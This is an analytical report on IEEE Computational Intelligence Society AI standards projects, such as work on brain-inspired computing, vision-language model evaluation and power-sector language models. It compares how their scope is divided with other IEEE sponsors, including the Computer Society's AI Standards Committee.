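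P3706 is about computing methods that imitate the structure or function of nervous systems. One example is the spiking neural network, in which artificial neurons send a pulse only when their input builds up past a threshold. IEEE SA's *Guide for Brain-Inspired Computing and Intelligent Systems Applications* lists five uses:

- detecting defects in substation equipment
- recognizing the behavior of personnel across different terminals
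- detecting intrusions into high-voltage areas
- assessing the health of critical equipment, such as converter transformers, and forecasting faults
- predicting the output of a single wind or solar station over very short periods

The original title did not mention the power grid, so the range of uses is now narrower, though the range of technology is not. The definition also includes "hybrid neural networks" and models that mimic learning or decision-making, which could cover much ordinary machine learning. A power company would need a clearer boundary to know which products the guide covers.

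P3781 addresses that kind of problem for "quantum AI", which can mean running a learning algorithm on a quantum computer, using conventional AI to control quantum hardware, or borrowing ideas from quantum physics for a program that runs on an ordinary computer. The working group will define such terms and arrange them in a hierarchy, according to the scope in IEEE SA's *Standard for Taxonomy and Terminology in Quantum Artificial Intelligence*. The committee has a use for the result because it is also sponsoring P3980, a guide to computing that combines quantum and conventional machines.

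P3982 covers models that process both images and text, for instance to answer a question about a photograph. IEEE SA's *Standard for Vision Language Models Evaluation* sets out two tiers of tests. Basic tasks use scenes such as animals, buildings and landscapes, while application tasks include making short videos and advertising. The tests are meant to assess functionality, accuracy, safety and reliability.

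P3982 will be a standard rather than a guide, but its scope covers metrics and methods and does not mention a pass mark. It may therefore specify how evaluators must test a model without specifying how well the model must perform. P2976 must specify both for its label to be meaningful. An evaluation standard is also weakened if developers train their models on the published test questions. The working group will have to decide whether to fix the questions or only the procedure for choosing them.

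The Board approved four more projects on 10 December 2025. P3900 is a guide to federated learning for electricity consumption data. Federated learning lets several parties train a model without pooling their raw data. P3901 is a guide to networks that supply computing power for AI in the electricity sector. IEEE SA's *Standard for Inference Engine Adaptability of Large-Scale Deep Learning Models* (P3904) sets requirements for inference engines, the software that runs trained models, and includes methods for evaluating their efficiency and adaptability to different platforms. IEEE SA's *Standard for Large Model Inference Systems for Intelligent Terminal Devices* (P3905) concerns large models on phones, wearables and other devices with limited resources. Its scope includes compressing models, saving energy and protecting privacy.

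The Board approved five more projects on 26 March 2026. Besides P3980, they are P3939 on diagnosing industrial defects from infrared images, P3946 on computing for exchanging power between vehicles and the grid, P3950 on predicting time series with transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), and P3981 on data interfaces and computing for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels. The Board approved P3982 in June and no other CIS/SC projects between then and 17 September 2026. None of the 13 projects had become a published standard by that date.

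The committee has clearly moved away from general data formats, but only partly toward evaluation and terminology. Of the 13 projects, P3702 and P3982 are mainly about evaluation, and P3781 is about terminology. Most of the others give guidance on using a technique or set requirements for a type of system. Seven of the 13 are guides, which impose no requirements.

The power industry accounts for much of the change. Six of the 13 titles concern electricity supply or its users, and Xi Chen of the State Grid Corporation of China, the committee's chair in 2025, leads P3702. Other IEEE committees also opened many power-sector projects over the same period, including several on AI in the Computer Society, so this does not show that one company is steering the program. The committee is still working to help systems exchange data, and P3981 applies that aim to a particular industry, where the equipment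 that must exchange data already exists.

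## How the work is divided with other IEEE sponsors

Committees in many parts of IEEE develop AI standards, each within its own scope, and no single body is in charge. IEEE counts more than 100 AI-related standards among its achievements, while CIS/SC has published two standards of any kind.

CIS/SC takes its scope from the society's field of interest, which consists of techniques such as neural networks. The Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC) instead defines its scope by what people do with AI. According to the invitation to its first meeting (IEEE Computer Society, 2021), it is responsible for standards that "enable the governance and practice of artificial intelligence" in connection with machine learning, algorithms and data. The committee first met on 22 February 2021, twelve days after the Board approved P2976.

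Nearly all current machine learning uses neural networks, so a project on large language models fits both scopes. NesCom checks that the right society is sponsoring a project, but more than one society is suitable in such cases. The choice probably depends on which committee the proposers already know.

Several other sponsors also work on AI:

- The Computer Society's Knowledge Engineering Standards Committee (C/KESC) deals with ways to organize knowledge for machines, such as knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. One of its projects, P3701.1, is a method for benchmarking large models that use such knowledge in manufacturing, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Performance Benchmarking of Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models in Manufacturing*.
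- The Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) sponsors many of the 7000-series standards, which deal with ethics. IEEE 7014.1-2026, for example, recommends practices for AI systems that imitate empathy.
- A board for entity projects, which belongs to IEEE SA itself, sponsors P8000.1 on assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. The P8000 working group received an existing specification to build on, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*.

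A standard's number does not reliably identify its sponsor. IEEE SA lists IEEE 7015-2026, on AI literacy, under C/AISC, while P7007.1, on ethical robots, belongs to the Robotics and Automation Society.

### Output in 2026

IEEE SA published four lists of Board approvals between February and September 2026. They contain the following numbers of new projects and new standards:

| Approval dates | C/AISC projects | C/AISC standards | CIS/SC projects | CIS/SC standards |
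|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 March | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 May and 4 June | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 June, 20 July and 17 September | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

These are not totals for the year, since IEEE SA (2026) announced another series of Board meetings from 21 September.

The gap is much smaller in new projects than in standards. CIS/SC has had at least 16 new projects since June 2025. Besides the 13 described above, IEEE SA's list of 10 September 2025 includes P3728 on errors in wind power forecasts, P3732 on computing in the power industry, and P3758 on how well AI hardware and software adapt to large models.

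Timing partly explains the lack of new CIS/SC standards. C/AISC's IEEE 3549-2026, on running language models efficiently, took almost 18 months from PAR approval to approval as a standard, and none of the 16 CIS/SC projects had been open that long by 17 September 2026. Timing does not explain why P2976 has not yet produced a standard.

The counts do not measure importance or use. IEEE 2863-2026, on how organizations should govern their AI, counts the same as IEEE 3348-2026, on generating two-dimensional digital clothes models of real people. The Computer Society also does AI work outside C/AISC. According to IEEE SA, the society's Smart Manufacturing committee opened 14 projects on 12 February. At least nine of their titles concern AI, including three on industrial agents.

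In *Artificial Intelligence vs Computational Intelligence* (2021), Bruno Di Stefano argued that CIS handles most AI matters within IEEE because IEEE has no AI society. The article borrows a distinction from the researcher James Bezdek, who associated AI with "hard" computing, based on crisp binary logic, and computational intelligence with "soft" computing, meaning neural networks, fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms. Di Stefano has been active in CIS since 2007, according to IEEE Toronto's *Bruno Di Stefano*.

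If neural networks belong to computational intelligence, most of today's AI falls within the society's field, but that does not mean CIS handles most of the work. The claim that it does may be truer of research than of standards, though approval lists cannot show whether it is. For standards, the claim was easier to defend in March 2021, when C/AISC had only just met and CIS/SC had just opened P2976, but it does not fit the record since then.

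### Explainable AI

C/AISC already has a guide to explainable AI (XAI), IEEE 2894-2024, which the Board approved on 15 February 2024. IEEE SA (2024) describes it as a blueprint for building, deploying and managing machine learning models with XAI methods. The guide defines XAI, matches types of XAI method to suitable situations, and covers how to evaluate the methods' performance. IEEE SA dates the PAR to June 2023, but 2894 is a lower number than 2976, so the work probably began earlier under a previous PAR.

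The guide and P2976 mostly complement each other. A lender with a neural network could use the guide to choose an explanation tool and a way to test it, then use P2976 to find out what result would qualify the network as "explainable". The documents overlap in defining and evaluating XAI, and their definitions could conflict. If a network with an attached explanation tool meets the guide's definition but not P2976's, the lender could follow the guide carefully and still fail to qualify. The P2976 group could avoid this by adopting the guide's definitions or explaining where it departs from them.

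A direct contradiction is more likely with an SSIT project. In February 2026 the Board approved P3953, a standard for the safety, reliability and "explainable deployment" of chatbots and similar applications built on language models. A chatbot that recommends loan decisions and explains them to applicants could fall under both P3953 and P2976, and both can include mandatory requirements. If P3953 limited explanations to the three main factors for clarity, and P2976 required every factor that changed the decision, no single explanation of a decision that depended on five factors could satisfy both.

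### Large models in the power sector

C/AISC's P3378.7 covers large models in the power industry. The Board approved its PAR almost nine months before P3702's, and P3378.7 has a much wider scope than P3702. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Standard for Technical Requirements for Large-Scale Deep Learning Models*, it will define a reference architecture, from computing infrastructure and data to models, agents and applications. It will also set requirements for abilities such as language, vision and time-series prediction, and for uses in planning, grid operation, equipment maintenance and electricity markets.

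P3702 complements P3378.7 by offering ways to test language models for power companies. But a requirement for language ability also needs a test, so the two documents could overlap or conflict. Suppose P3378.7 required a score of 75% on multiple-choice questions about transformer faults, while P3702 recommended open-ended questions. A model that scored 80% on the multiple-choice test and 45% on the open-ended one would conform to the standard but look unfit for use under the guide. P3702 could not override P3378.7 because it is only a guide.

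P3702 also has to fit with IEEE 3378-2025, C/AISC's general standard on evaluating large models. That standard covers tasks, metrics and evaluation requirements, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2025). Narrowing P3702 from large models to language models helped, because it left less to duplicate.

Another CIS/SC guide, P3901, overlaps with P3378.7 on infrastructure. According to IEEE SA, the guide covers the architecture of AI computing networks for the power sector, model management, and ways to speed up training and inference. P3378.7 will set requirements for computing and network resources in the same industry. A company that followed the guide when building its network might later have to change the network to meet the standard.

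The Consumer Technology Society has already published a standard in this area, IEEE 3834-2025. It specifies how to build collections of text and other data for training language models on energy markets and includes methods for assessing the models, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Energy Market Corpus Construction Framework for Large Language Models* (2025). A utility that wanted to test a model for electricity trading could therefore end up with documents from three societies.

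### Inference software and time series

The closest overlap between CIS/SC and C/AISC is in inference, the running of trained models. IEEE 3549-2026 specifies an architecture, functional requirements, performance metrics and evaluation methods for systems that make language models run more efficiently, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for Inference Optimization Systems of Large Language Models* (2026). CIS/SC's P3904 has a similar scope for inference engines, which often include optimization, so one product could easily fall under both.

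The choice of metric could then decide which product looks better. Suppose engine A serves 50 users at once at 20 words a second each, while engine B serves five users at 100 words a second each. A has twice the total output, 1,000 words a second against 500, but B is five times as fast for each user. If one standard measured total output and the other measured speed per user, they would rank the engines in opposite orders. The P3904 group can still avoid this by reusing the metrics in IEEE 3549, which is already complete.

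Work on time series is easier to divide. On 26 March 2026 the Board approved both P3998, a C/AISC standard on the format of time-series data, and P3950, the CIS/SC guide to predicting time series with transformers. The guide could recommend the C/AISC format.

### Ways to coordinate

Committees can sponsor a project jointly and share responsibility for it, as with P7999. CIS/SC hoped to sponsor projects on games this way, but never completed the vocabulary that was to come first.

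The Standards Board can also transfer projects. In December 2024 it moved 13 projects and 11 standards, many of them on virtual reality and 3D images, between two committees of the Computer Society. IEEE SA (2024) lists the transfer under the consent agenda, which covers items that NesCom approves together without separate discussion. A transfer of this size is therefore easy when nobody objects, but this one stayed within a single society, whereas moving P3702 to C/AISC, for instance, would transfer a project from one society to another.

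Sometimes a subject moves from one sponsor to another without a formal transfer of the project. In September 2025 the Board withdrew P3185, a Computer Society project for a standard on hybrid quantum-classical computing. Six months later it approved CIS/SC's P3980, a guide to applying the same technology. It is unclear whether the same people proposed both.

NesCom can defer a PAR so that another committee can review it first. In January 2025 the Industrial Electronics Society proposed P3567, a guide to assessing the life cycle of power equipment made from composite materials. According to IEEE SA, NesCom voted seven to four to defer it until the Power and Energy Society's transmission and distribution committee had reviewed it. NesCom recommended approval at its next meeting, and the project stayed with the Industrial Electronics Society. The delay of about two months is minor compared with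 the benefit of catching a conflict before a working group starts drafting, but the close vote suggests that NesCom does not require such reviews lightly.

Liaison can be much less formal. The IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page lists CIS as a related technical community. Galpin (2026), the Computer Society's vice president for standards activities, sends the society's committee chairs a newsletter about newly approved projects and standards and asks them to pass it on. Galpin (2026) also sent a later issue to the society's technical activities committee, to start "bridging the divide" between the two parts of the society. The newsletter may help people find projects to join, but the Board has already approved the PARs by then, so it comes too late to prevent an overlap in scope. Because the newsletter is for the Computer Society, CIS/SC may also have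 to learn about C/AISC's plans in other ways.

### Whether several sponsors are better than one

Having several sponsors gives IEEE expertise that one committee would struggle to assemble. The IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC) has about 80 members, from universities, the City of Toronto, and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Nvidia. None lists an electricity company as their affiliation, whereas CIS/SC's chair in 2025 worked for the State Grid Corporation of China. C/AISC can recruit power engineers to its working groups, which draft the standards, but CIS/SC already has contacts in the industry.

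Parallel work also helps when a project stalls. P2976 has been delayed, but developers who wanted IEEE's advice on explainable AI have had IEEE 2894 since 2024. If IEEE had allowed only one project on the subject, they might have had no IEEE advice to use.

The drawback is that users have to work out which document to follow. Trustworthiness is an example, although CIS/SC has no project devoted to it. C/AISC has P3396, on defining and evaluating AI risk, safety and trustworthiness. SSIT has P7022, on requirements and criteria for trustworthy generative AI in businesses, which the Board approved in March 2026, according to IEEE SA. P8000.1 was originally meant to provide only a method of assessment, but in 2026 the Board approved a new title that adds "criteria". A company could meet one set of IEEE criteria and fail another.

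IEEE has published standards that conflict with other rules before. T&D World's *NEETRAC Examines Implications of IEEE Entity Standards for North American Utilities* (2026) gives the view of NEETRAC, a consortium of 33 North American utilities and equipment makers. NEETRAC objects to IEEE 1863-2019, a guide to designing overhead power lines. The guide uses the wind speed expected once in 50 years, while the US safety code requires the higher speed expected once in 100 years. A Power and Energy Society subcommittee submitted 194 objections to the guide's publication. NEETRAC reports that IEEE SA's representatives took a "buyer beware" position, under which all standards are equal and users must decide which ones meet their needs.

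NEETRAC's members have a commercial interest in North American rules, and it objects to standards that organizations develop under the entity method, mainly in China. Its examples do not concern AI, and having one sponsor for all the work would not have removed the difference between the two countries' practices. But CIS/SC also leaves technical review to the balloters, so they are the most likely to notice if P3904 and IEEE 3549 conflict.

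The ballot on the revision of XES showed that there may not be many volunteers to review drafts. NEETRAC says that it and the subcommittee submitted 79 comments on another standard, IEEE 2870, and that the other balloters submitted only one. Every additional project competes for the same volunteers. Engineers who understand inference software can read both committees' drafts, but few will have time to do it thoroughly. That is a better reason to sponsor future work on inference jointly than to merge IEEE 2894 and P2976, which serve different purposes.
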